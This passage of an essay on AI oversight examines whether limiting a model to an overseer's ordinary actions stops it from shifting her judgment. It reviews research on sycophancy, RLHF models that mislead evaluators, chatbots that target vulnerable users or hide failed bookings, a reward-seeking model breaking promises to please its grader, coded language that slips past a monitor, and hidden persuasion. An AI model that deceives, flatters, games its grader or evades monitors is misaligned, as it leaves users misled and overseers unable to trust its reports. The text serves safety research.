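In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, opinions about current events shifted, but party loyalty and dislike of the other side, which tend to be deeply held, resisted change. An overseer's judgment, such as an engineer's opinion of a new alloy, is probably more like an opinion about current events, so it may be easier to shift than a voter's party loyalty.

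### From weeks to years

Suppose a feed shifts people by 0.05 standard deviations every three months, well below what Nyhan and colleagues could rule out. The total reaches one standard deviation in five years if the shifts add up, but never exceeds 0.1 if half of the accumulated shift fades every three months. A three-month experiment can't distinguish these cases.

Most participants had also used the platforms long before the experiments began. Removing an influence after years of exposure measures how quickly people recover from it, which may be very different from how strongly it affected them at first. Gauthier and colleagues' results suggest that this matters, since switching the algorithm on had an effect but switching it off didn't. But researchers have ethical reasons to choose the less informative test. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it because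 they didn't want to risk polarising people.

Experiments on individuals also miss effects that reach everyone at once. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that ranking algorithms may change what people write. If angry posts reach more readers, people have a reason to write more of them. Both the treated group and the control group then see angrier posts, so comparing the two groups can't detect the effect.

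Some of these considerations suggest that long-run effects are larger than the experiments found, but people also get bored, hear from friends and change their minds back, so years of exposure could matter a great deal or very little. A long sequence of ordinary actions may therefore be unsafe even if each month of it looks harmless.

### Limiting the shift instead of the action

Carroll and colleagues propose limiting how far a recommender shifts people's preferences, whatever it recommends. The designers choose "safe shifts", which are preference changes they trust, such as those that would occur under a policy they consider harmless. They then estimate what people's preferences would be under these safe shifts and penalise the recommender for moving people away from those preferences.

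Let $u_t$ be a person's preferences at time $t$, $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ the preferences they would have had under the trusted policy, and $x_t$ the item they pick. The product $x_t \cdot u_t$ is the value of that item to someone with preferences $u_t$. The distance between the two developments is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right].$$

For example, if a video is worth 0.8 to someone now but would have been worth 0.3 to them under the trusted policy, it adds 0.5 to the distance. A video worth the same to them in both cases adds nothing, however unusual it is.

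Carroll and colleagues tested this in their simulation with two reference points: the tastes people started with and the tastes they would have developed with a random feed. The recommender's goal gave equal weight to engagement and to how well its recommendations suited each set of tastes. The following table shows how the recommendations scored by each standard.

| Value of the recommendations, judged by | Short-sighted | Long-run | Long-run with penalty |
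|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes people had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Tastes people started with | 1.99 | -0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes they would have had with a random feed | 2.01 | -1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced the long-run system's engagement by about 30%, which a company might find hard to accept. But people would have been much happier with its recommendations by their original standards.

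This approach doesn't need the support assumption. The agent may do things that no editor would do, but it may not move people's preferences far from where the trusted policy would have left them, even through a sequence of ordinary choices. A cap on whole histories also limits gradual shifts, without anyone having to measure them, but over thousands of recommendations it leaves the agent very little freedom. Carroll and colleagues' penalty restricts the agent only where its choices affect what people want.

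This approach requires someone to predict the effects of recommendations, which keeping to ordinary actions seemed to make unnecessary. Carroll and colleagues use records of what people saw and chose to train a model of how preferences change. They also have to assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices, because nobody can observe preferences directly. Since earlier recommendations have already influenced real users, designers may have to work out what those users were like before.

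In the simulation, a recommender trained with the learned model did almost as well as one trained with the true dynamics. The learned model also ranked the policies correctly, but its largest error was a dangerous overestimate. It gave an unpenalised system a total score of 7.17 on the three standards in the table, when the true total was 3.36. Its score for the penalised system was nearly right. A capable agent that trained against such a model for longer might find shifts that the model does not detect, much as a reward-seeking agent finds the errors in a model of its overseer.

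Developers could instead measure the shift in real overseers by randomly assigning some to work with the agent and others to work without it. But to have a good chance of detecting a shift of 0.12 standard deviations, they would need about 1,100 overseers in each group. With ten in each group, they could reliably detect only shifts of about 1.3 standard deviations, by which time much of the damage would be done. It would be easier to ask each overseer to judge a set of old cases again every few months. This would show whether their judgments had changed, but not whether the agent had caused the change or whether it was an improvement.

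### The choice of baseline

The most serious objection to this remedy is that no baseline is neutral. If the baseline is someone's initial preferences, penalising any departure from it treats every change of mind as damage. Carroll and colleagues call this baseline "very crude" and say they don't want a system that actively keeps people's preferences static.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish a system with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them. The first would leave people free to change their minds after hearing a good argument, while the second might keep the argument from them. A penalty for departing from the baseline creates an incentive to preserve preferences, so an agent under such a penalty might avoid teaching its overseer anything that would change what she wants.

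People's tastes can still change under a random feed, and Carroll and colleagues call these changes "natural". They would ideally like to know how someone's tastes would develop if that person could see and process everything available, and they use a random feed as a practical substitute. But a random feed still reflects what people have produced. If a site has ten times as many videos about one diet as about another, the feed will show the first diet about ten times as often. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the random feed also moved people's tastes away from where they began, in the opposite direction from the other recommenders. The two baselines therefore imply different answers about where people's tastes should end up, and giving them equal weight is itself a choice about what is good for people.

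A chronological feed isn't necessarily neutral, even though it sorts posts only by time. When Guess and colleagues gave people such a feed, the amount of political and untrustworthy content they saw increased on both Facebook and Instagram. Switching the algorithm off also doesn't undo its past effects, because a chronological feed depends on whom people follow, which the algorithm may already have influenced. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, people who had spent seven weeks on the algorithmic feed would have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts on their chronological feeds than people who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout.

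One also can't simply exempt the changes that people make for themselves. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a user who independently becomes interested in politics and starts clicking on occasional political articles. The system would serve this user badly if it kept its old model of their tastes, but if it updated the model, it could treat a shift it had caused as the user's own choice.

The objection shows that the penalty isn't impartial, but the penalty can still be a safeguard if people have good reason to accept its baseline. Carroll and colleagues don't claim that their list of safe shifts is complete, and they expect the penalty to block some harmless changes. For an overseer, a reasonable baseline might be how her preferences would develop if she worked with a competent human colleague she trusted. She could agree to this baseline before the agent started work, when it hadn't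 yet influenced her preferences. But the baseline would include the colleague's bad habits. If people tend to stop checking the reports of colleagues they trust, the agent could let her stop checking its reports without penalty.

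## Sycophancy: approval won by agreement

Sycophancy is an AI's habit of telling its user or grader what that person wants to hear. Colleagues who like each other also often agree too easily, and a human assistant who hopes for a good review has more reason to. Sycophancy tests the support assumption more directly than a recommender's feed does, because the AI influences the judgment of the same person whose approval trains it.

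### Why ratings reward agreement

Suppose 80% of an overseer's plans are good. When an assistant agrees with her, she gives it a good rating 90% of the time. When it correctly tells her that a plan is bad, she gives it a good rating only 60% of the time, because she is fair-minded but doesn't always follow the argument. An assistant that always agrees gets good ratings for 90% of its answers. One that is always right gets them for 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%. Training on her ratings therefore favours the assistant that always agrees, although it is wrong about every bad plan.

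Real raters have several such weaknesses. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that people like having their views confirmed, often rate an answer before its bad effects appear, and can't see everything the AI did.

Human assistants also agree too much. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) note in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* that "yes-men" are a common explanation for why the very powerful can lose touch with reality. If a human assistant goes along with half of the overseer's bad plans, an AI that goes along with all of them does so only twice as often. A density-ratio cap of 10 on the whole history would still let the AI do this three times in a row, because the ratio would reach only 8.

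Using the overseer's own policy as the base makes sycophancy worse. If the AI predicts what she would say about her own plan, it will nearly always predict that she would call it good. Staying close to her policy then pushes the AI towards agreement even if agreement isn't rewarded.

### Evaluators who accepted more wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training language models on human feedback makes people easier to fool. The study used two small models. One chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve competition problems.

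The researchers trained two versions of the first model. One learned from a reward model that imitated people's judgments of arguments on the same task, and the other from a reward model based on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, the researchers first watched how people check code and found that people mostly write a few simple tests. They therefore rewarded the program-writing model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

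They then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. Evaluators had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, earned more for correct verdicts, and didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training. The following table shows how often the evaluators accepted a wrong output.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
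|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. In the first of these set-ups, evaluators gave the wrong verdict 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than random guessing. In the programming set-up, evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

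The question-answering model had learned to argue more consistently for wrong answers, quote passages selectively and invent more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and avoided the obvious mistakes that people look for first. Its wrong programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote, though it had never seen those tests in training.

The time limits matter, since three minutes is very little for a passage of several thousand words. An overseer with a day would catch more errors, but overseers hand work to an AI largely to save time, so many will also be in a hurry.

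### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues went further by training chatbots on feedback from the users themselves. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation, because using real people would have been expensive and possibly harmful. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot on the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones, then repeated this with the new version. Most experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training.

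There were four settings:

- A user with a problem such as gambling or drug use asks a therapy chatbot for advice.
- A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails and only the chatbot sees the error.
- A user is considering a risky action, such as trying a cigarette for the first time.
- A user asks a political question in a way that reveals their own opinion.

The simulated users rewarded the chatbots for telling them what they wanted to hear, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot encouraged people to take drugs or steal. The booking chatbot told users that failed bookings had succeeded. The third chatbot stopped mentioning risks, and the fourth agreed with political views, however extreme.

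The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users vulnerable, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement, while the rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot learned to give the vulnerable users harmful encouragement and behave properly with everyone else. It could tell them apart by a description of their character, even if the description didn't mention gullibility. It learned the difference even faster when the vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. When the two groups' opening messages were identical, it used the conversation to guess who was vulnerable, and behaved harmfully with 75% of the vulnerable users and 20% of the others.

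Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after training, and showed none when only 2% of users were vulnerable. An overseer who audited a random sample of conversations might also miss the problem, since 98% of them would be fine.

In the experiment, a small minority of such users was enough. How common they are in reality is unknown, and the experiment wasn't designed to estimate it. A laboratory with many overseers could have the same weakness if one of them approved anything that came with a compliment.

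### Which behaviours were ordinary

Only ordinary actions count against the support assumption, so the following table sorts the behaviours from these two experiments by whether an honest and sensible overseer would ever do the same.

| Learned behaviour | Would such an overseer ever do it? |
|---|---|
| Agreeing with someone's political opinion | Yes |
| Leaving out a risk when giving advice | Yes |
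| Asking whether a traveller really wants to go | Yes |
| Quoting only the passages that support an answer | Yes |
| Writing a program that is hard to read | Yes |
| Inventing statistics | No |
| Telling a customer that a failed booking succeeded | No |
| Encouraging an addict to take methamphetamine | No |

An advantage of the strict restriction is that it would have prevented the last three, which include the most harmful behaviour in either experiment.

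But the ordinary behaviours were enough to mislead people. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment is the best evidence, because the model could not invent evidence or lie about its actions. It wrote messy code that had no obvious errors and passed a few simple tests, as programmers do every day. Evaluators still accepted 18 percentage points more of its wrong programs.

Williams and colleagues also ran something close to a test of the restriction. They had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data. In the booking setting, they showed it the failed tool calls and told it that hiding errors from the user was deception. The chatbot stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking if they were sure about New York in this weather. A travel agent might well say the same,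 which is probably why GPT-4o-mini didn't remove those conversations.

It also matters whose behaviour counts as ordinary. Wen and colleagues' question-answering model was already inventing evidence before it was trained on feedback, though less convincingly. Restricting the model to an honest overseer's policy would rule out invented statistics, but restricting it to its own earlier policy, as developers usually do, would not.

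### How near the models stayed to their starting points

Neither experiment shows what would happen under a tight limit on divergence. Wen and colleagues trained with proximal policy optimisation "following common RLHF practices", which usually include a KL penalty for diverging from the starting model. Their training probably included one, but its strength and the resulting divergence are unclear.

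Williams and colleagues used a method called KTO, for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from separate good and bad examples. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the method compares the trained model $\pi_\theta$ with a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A good answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ gets the value

$$\sigma\!\left(\beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \mathrm{KL}\right)\right),$$

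where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that levels off at 1, so the model gains less and less from making a good answer even more likely.

This constrains the model only loosely. The experiments used $\beta = 0.1$. Ignoring the KL term, when an answer is already 22,000 times as likely as under the reference model, training still pushes its probability up 79% as strongly as at the start. Each round also started from the previous round's model. If that model was also the new reference, the limit moved with each round.

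An early version of the experiment worked even more like a quantilizer, because the chatbot learned to copy the best-rated conversations. The results were similar, although training was slower and less reliable. If each round keeps the best sixteenth of conversations and the model copies them perfectly, one round is a quantilizer with $q = 1/16$. Five such rounds can make a conversation about a million times as likely as it was at the start.

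Averaging divergence over users can also hide targeting. Suppose the base model encourages a harmful plan in one conversation in a thousand, and the trained model does so in every conversation with a vulnerable user. The trained model's divergence from the base model is then $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats, for those users. If they are 2% of all users and the model is otherwise unchanged, the average is only 0.14 nats, far below the budget of 2.3 from earlier examples. A density-ratio cap of 10 applied to each user separately would limit the harmful encouragement to 1% of conversations with any user.

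### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. The company began withdrawing the update three days after the release was complete. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

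The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. This assessment was early and did not come from a controlled experiment, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

The new model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released it.

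A trial like this can't detect sycophancy, because it measures whether people like a model that flatters them. The company was also an overseer here, and it relied on their approval to judge an update that had been trained to win that approval. The few experts who objected judged the model by their own standard of how it ought to behave.

Most of what the model did was ordinary, since friends also flatter each other, share each other's anger and encourage rash decisions. People were alarmed by how often the model did these things.

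### What agreement does to judgment

Myra Cheng and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, including one where people discussed a real conflict from their own lives. A sycophantic AI left participants more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

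A 50% increase is an average density ratio of only 1.5. Nobody can say for certain who was right in each quarrel, but the sycophantic answers made people more confident whether or not they were right, which is how a judgment stops depending on the facts. The ratings would then reward the AI for giving such answers.

Chandra and colleagues ask whether better reasoning would protect people. Their model has a user who wants to know whether some claim is true, for example that vaccines are safe, and who starts out 50% confident. The claim is in fact true. Each round of conversation goes as follows:

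1. The user states an opinion, choosing each side as often as her confidence in it suggests.
2. The chatbot finds two facts, each of which has a 60% chance of supporting the truth.
3. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic one reports whichever supports the opinion she has just stated. In one version of the model it may also make something up.
4. The user updates her confidence by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

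Consider a sycophantic chatbot that reports only true facts, choosing between two each time a user voices an opinion. When she voices the false opinion, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the two facts supports it, whereas an impartial chatbot would give her a supporting fact only 40% of the time. Each fact changes her odds by a factor of 1.5, so she becomes 99% sure of the falsehood once she has heard 12 more facts for it than against it. The chance that this ever happens is $(2/3)^{12}$, or 0.8%, with an impartial chatbot, and about 15% with one that picks a fact that agrees with her whenever it can.

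This sycophant says only things that an impartial chatbot could also say, and it reports any fact at most twice as often as the impartial chatbot would. Capping that ratio at 2 for each message would therefore allow everything the sycophant does, but capping it at 10 for the whole conversation would keep the risk below 8%.

Chandra and colleagues then warn the user that the chatbot may be sycophantic, and she works out from the conversation how sycophantic it is. This makes her much less likely to end up sure of the falsehood, but for some degrees of sycophancy she still does so more often than with an impartial chatbot. A chatbot that selects true facts misleads this wary user more than one that invents facts, probably because selection is harder to detect.

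The paper's title makes this last result sound worse than it is. If the wary user starts with accurate beliefs about what kinds of chatbot exist, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood is at most 1 in 99, averaged over all those kinds. This follows from Bayes' rule, since evidence can make a falsehood look 99 times as likely as the truth at most 1 time in 99. Chandra and colleagues reply, reasonably, that a tiny increase in risk still affects many people when a billion use chatbots.

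### Siding with the grader

An AI may try to please its users because it cares about them, or because it has learned to work out what its grader rewards. The two motives look the same as long as the grader rewards good work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart.

Researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. For each test, they made two copies of a version and trained both on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the automated grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. It then had to complete a coding task that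 was hard to finish without that tool.

A version from late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task finished, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader wanted honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version showed a similarly large difference on a second task, falsifying a report.

An honest overseer would never break a promise, but most of the study concerned choices that anyone might make, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in a program. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model also sided with the grader more on these choices as training went on, while its preferences among users, leadership and the law changed much less. A model that picks quotation marks to suit the grader is only selecting among ordinary actions, so no single choice is suspicious, and restricting the model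 to ordinary actions would still allow all of them.

The grader in these experiments was a program, so no person's judgment changed. The beliefs were also artificial, and OpenAI trained the model further before releasing it. But a model that adjusts its work to suit a program would have the same reason to adjust it to suit an overseer, even where she is mistaken.

### Removing the incentive instead of the action

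If training rewards an AI for winning approval, the simplest alternative is to reward correctness directly. When Wen and colleagues did this, their models misled evaluators much less than the ones they had trained on imitations of human judgment. But this requires a way to check the answer, and people mostly need an overseer's approval when they have no such check. Three other proposals keep the overseer and try to ensure that the AI gains nothing by influencing her.

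In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed decoupled approval, which separates the action the agent takes from the action the overseer rates. Suppose one of the alloy tester's actions puts the overseer in a generous mood and adds 0.3 to every rating she gives that day. In normal training, the tester gets this bonus whenever it takes that action, so it learns to take it. With decoupled approval, the tester takes one action but asks her to rate another, separately drawn action. The bonus then goes to good and bad actions alike, so on average it doesn't affect what the tester learns.

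The method worked in simulated 3D worlds where the agent could tamper with its feedback. Its guarantee assumes, roughly, that corruption affects the ratings of all actions in the same way. Sycophancy usually breaks this assumption, because the flattery is in the text that the overseer must read before rating it.

It helps a little more if someone other than the user rates the answers. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will rate its answer, so it can't target that person's weaknesses. It can still learn what works on most people, as happened with Wen and colleagues' evaluators.

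*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes another approach. The designers mark part of the world as "delicate", meaning the agent shouldn't use it as a means to an end. The agent's reward counts only the effects of its actions that don't pass through that part. Suppose a warmly worded report raises the overseer's approval from 0.60 to 0.80, and 0.15 of the increase comes from her improved mood. If her mood is marked as delicate, the agent gets credit for only 0.05.

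Someone has to supply the causal model that splits the 0.20 this way. That may be feasible for the overseer's mood, but it is harder for her beliefs. A good report is supposed to win approval by changing what she believes, and a misleading report wins approval the same way. Marking her beliefs as delicate would therefore remove the reward for informing her along with the reward for misleading her. Williams and colleagues doubt that this or similar proposals are enough without unrealistic assumptions.

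The third proposal comes from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Its senior author is Rohin Shah, who had asked Kosoy about the paperclip maker's nanorobots. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent chooses an action for the sake of all the rewards that will follow. A MONA agent in state $s$ considers only the present step and chooses the action $a$ with the highest

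$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only because the overseer thinks each step is a good idea.

Suppose some small talk lowers the rating of today's report by 0.05 but makes the overseer more trusting, which adds 0.01 to each of the next 20 ratings. An ordinary agent gains 0.15 in total and learns to make small talk, but a MONA agent doesn't, because it counts only the 0.05 loss in today's rating. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, so it has nothing to gain from slowly changing the overseer's standards.

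MONA was tested in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which had to pass those tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were trivially easy to pass. With MONA, it earned less of the measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. In the second, a model assessed loan applications under a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality, and ordinary training taught it to convey the nationality in coded language. In the third, an agent in a simple grid world could block a camera to score twice for the same task. MONA prevented the unwanted strategy in all three.

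MONA works only if the overseer bases her approval on her own foresight and not on how things turned out. When Farquhar and colleagues let approval depend on outcomes, the unwanted strategies could return. MONA agents also miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. The researchers don't recommend the method for today's systems, whose risks they consider limited.

MONA does not prevent the simplest kind of sycophancy, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. If flattery raises the rating of today's report, a short-sighted agent will flatter, and it still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about how useful its current action will be. OpenAI's first explanation of the GPT-4o episode, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

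An AI that doesn't plan ahead can still gradually corrupt its overseer's judgment. The sycophant in Chandra and colleagues' model plans nothing and has no opinion about vaccines. It picks the fact that best supports what the user has just said, which makes her more certain and so more likely to say it again. MONA removes the AI's reason to lead an overseer toward a particular belief over many steps, but she can still end up there if each step that pleases her happens to push in the same direction.

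## Open and hidden persuasion compared

A sycophant agrees with whatever the overseer already thinks. An agent trying to change her mind can either argue openly for its position or steer her without her noticing. Open argument has influenced people more in the experiments that compare the two directly, although hidden influence sounds more dangerous.

### Arguing with facts

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models. Each model had to persuade the participant of a given position using one of several methods, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values or supplying facts and evidence. Models prompted to supply facts moved opinions by 10.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 8.3 points for models prompted only to be as persuasive as they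 could. Moral appeals moved opinions less than that general prompt did. Tailoring the argument to the participant added less than half a point on average.

The methods that led a model to make more checkable claims also persuaded people most. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Stating facts is about the most ordinary thing an agent can do. An overseer who wrote the alloy report herself would fill it with facts, and an agent that couldn't state any would be useless to her. So an agent restricted to ordinary actions can still persuade by stating facts, the most effective method in these experiments.

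The restriction rules out inventing facts, if the overseer would never do so, but this may make an agent only slightly less persuasive. In fact-checking, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate, and the more persuasive set-ups tended to produce less accurate claims. For example, 62% of one GPT-4o version's claims were accurate when it was told to supply facts, compared with 78% otherwise. But the errors don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive, though this is a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

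The study also tested choosing among ordinary replies. At each turn, a second model predicted which of 12 candidate replies would persuade the participant most, and the participant saw only that one. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive. The smallest one rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it roughly as persuasive as a much larger commercial model. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were more alike.

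Conversations averaged seven turns, so picking the best of 12 at each turn allows a density ratio of up to $12^7$, or about 36 million, over a whole conversation. A gain of two or three points is modest given such a loose limit.

### Debating champions and fundraisers

AI now persuades people better than the best human persuaders tested so far, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had 6,923 people chat with either an AI or a human, without telling them which. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more. None of the 275 human persuaders in the paper's first two studies beat the AI's average.

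The AI also did better when money was at stake. Compared with a control group, people gave about 7 pence more of a £1 bonus when asked by professional fundraisers, whose firm had collected for the same charity for years, and 21 pence more when asked by the AI.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When held to the debaters' length and speed, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. It then did only as well as debaters who had spent eight hours practising against it and studying its replies.

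Keeping an agent close to human behaviour therefore helps here, as long as the limit covers pace and length as well as content. Even then, the overseer would still face the equivalent of a well-coached champion. The limit would also help less with written reports, since people write long ones too, and a human engineer's report can easily contain 37 claims.

Participants were very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up (r = 0.05).

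### Eight weeks of hidden argument

All these people had agreed to have a conversation about the issue. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks, to find out how much it could persuade people who had not agreed to such a conversation.

After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally and at most once per conversation. Eight weeks later, these users' opinions had moved towards the chatbot's side by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same period and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. Their opinions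 moved by 0.36 standard deviations. On a specific proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the effect was about 1 percentage point for hidden persuasion and 21 for open persuasion.

But the groups differed in much more than secrecy. The chatbot found an opening to mention basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Counting only the users who saw the argument roughly doubles the effect, to 0.068.

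That leaves a factor of about five. The hidden argument was much shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Its effect had also had time to fade, whereas the open group answered the survey straight after their conversation. Among people who had an opening within a day of the final survey, the estimate for those reached was 0.14, although this comparison wasn't randomised.

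Velez and colleagues also ran a smaller test that comes closer to isolating the effect of secrecy. Before the main experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to take a positive view with some and a balanced view with others. The positive version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. One assigned task with a chatbot whose slant was hidden had about five times the effect of eight weeks in which the chatbot waited for openings.

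### When hidden influence is strong

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) compared open and hidden steering on the same task. They asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book, most of them with a chatbot's help, and picked a fifth of the books at random to promote. The table below shows how often people chose a promoted book and how well they could tell which books the chatbot had promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero on the second measure.

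| What the chatbot did | Chose a promoted book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Listed promoted books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Argued for them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Argued for them, with no label | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Argued for them and tried to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Compared with neutral descriptions, arguing for the promoted books added 29 points when the chatbot was open about it and 14 points when it hid what it was doing. Hiding halved the effect because the chatbot had to hold back. For example, it gave promoted books 29 more words than the others when it was hiding, compared with 64 more when it was open. But 14 points is still a large effect for persuasion that so few people could identify.

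The best predictor of success was how the chatbot described the other books. It added caveats or gave them only a flat sentence or two. Outright false claims were rare. Most of this behaviour was ordinary, since an honest bookseller also has reservations about some books and says little about others. But the chatbot chose its own tactics in each conversation, so they may not have caused people's choices. Choosing a cheap e-book is also a much smaller decision than approving an alloy.

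Hidden influence can also reach people through their own writing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The assistant changed both what they wrote and what they said they believed afterwards.

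Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this work in 2026, with 2,582 people and issues such as the death penalty and standardised testing. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, according to the abstract reprinted in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* The shift was about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. That is about as large as the shift from Velez and colleagues' open conversation, also on a five-point scale, and ten times as large as the shift from their eight weeks of hidden argument. Hidden influence therefore doesn't have to be weak, although the comparison is rough because the issues and comparison groups were different.

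*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) offers an explanation based on 19 interviews and records of 1,291 writing sessions. Reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them became central to the work and replaced coming up with ideas. The writers didn't notice the influence, and they felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

An overseer who drafts her assessment of the alloy with such an assistant would be in the same position. She would have chosen to keep every phrase in the final text. Few actions would fit the overseer's own behaviour better than suggesting words she then accepts as hers.

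Secrecy matters mostly because it limits how much an AI can say. The voters' chatbot had to wait for a chance to persuade and then be brief, so it achieved little. The shopping chatbot and the writing assistants didn't have to wait, because the task was already about the subject they were slanting, and people relied on them for material when they were deciding.

### Who notices, and whether warnings help

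Users in Velez and colleagues' study rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the comparison group did, by about 0.13 points on five-point scales. They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company could detect a difference that small by surveying thousands of users, but a single overseer could hardly rely on such a faint impression to notice persuasion.

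Software doesn't do much better. Shen and colleagues, who found that scores from manipulation detectors were a poor guide to how far beliefs had moved, also asked four language models to predict the movement from the transcripts. The predictions had a correlation of about 0.4 with the real shifts. The best model, GPT-4o, was wrong by an average of 14 points out of 100. Adding details of the person's background and personality didn't consistently improve the predictions.

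Those models are old, and newer ones may predict better. An agent could use such predictions to choose what to say. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.46. If a predictor were equally accurate at ranking drafts for a single reader, an agent using it would get a little under half the effect it could get with perfect predictions.

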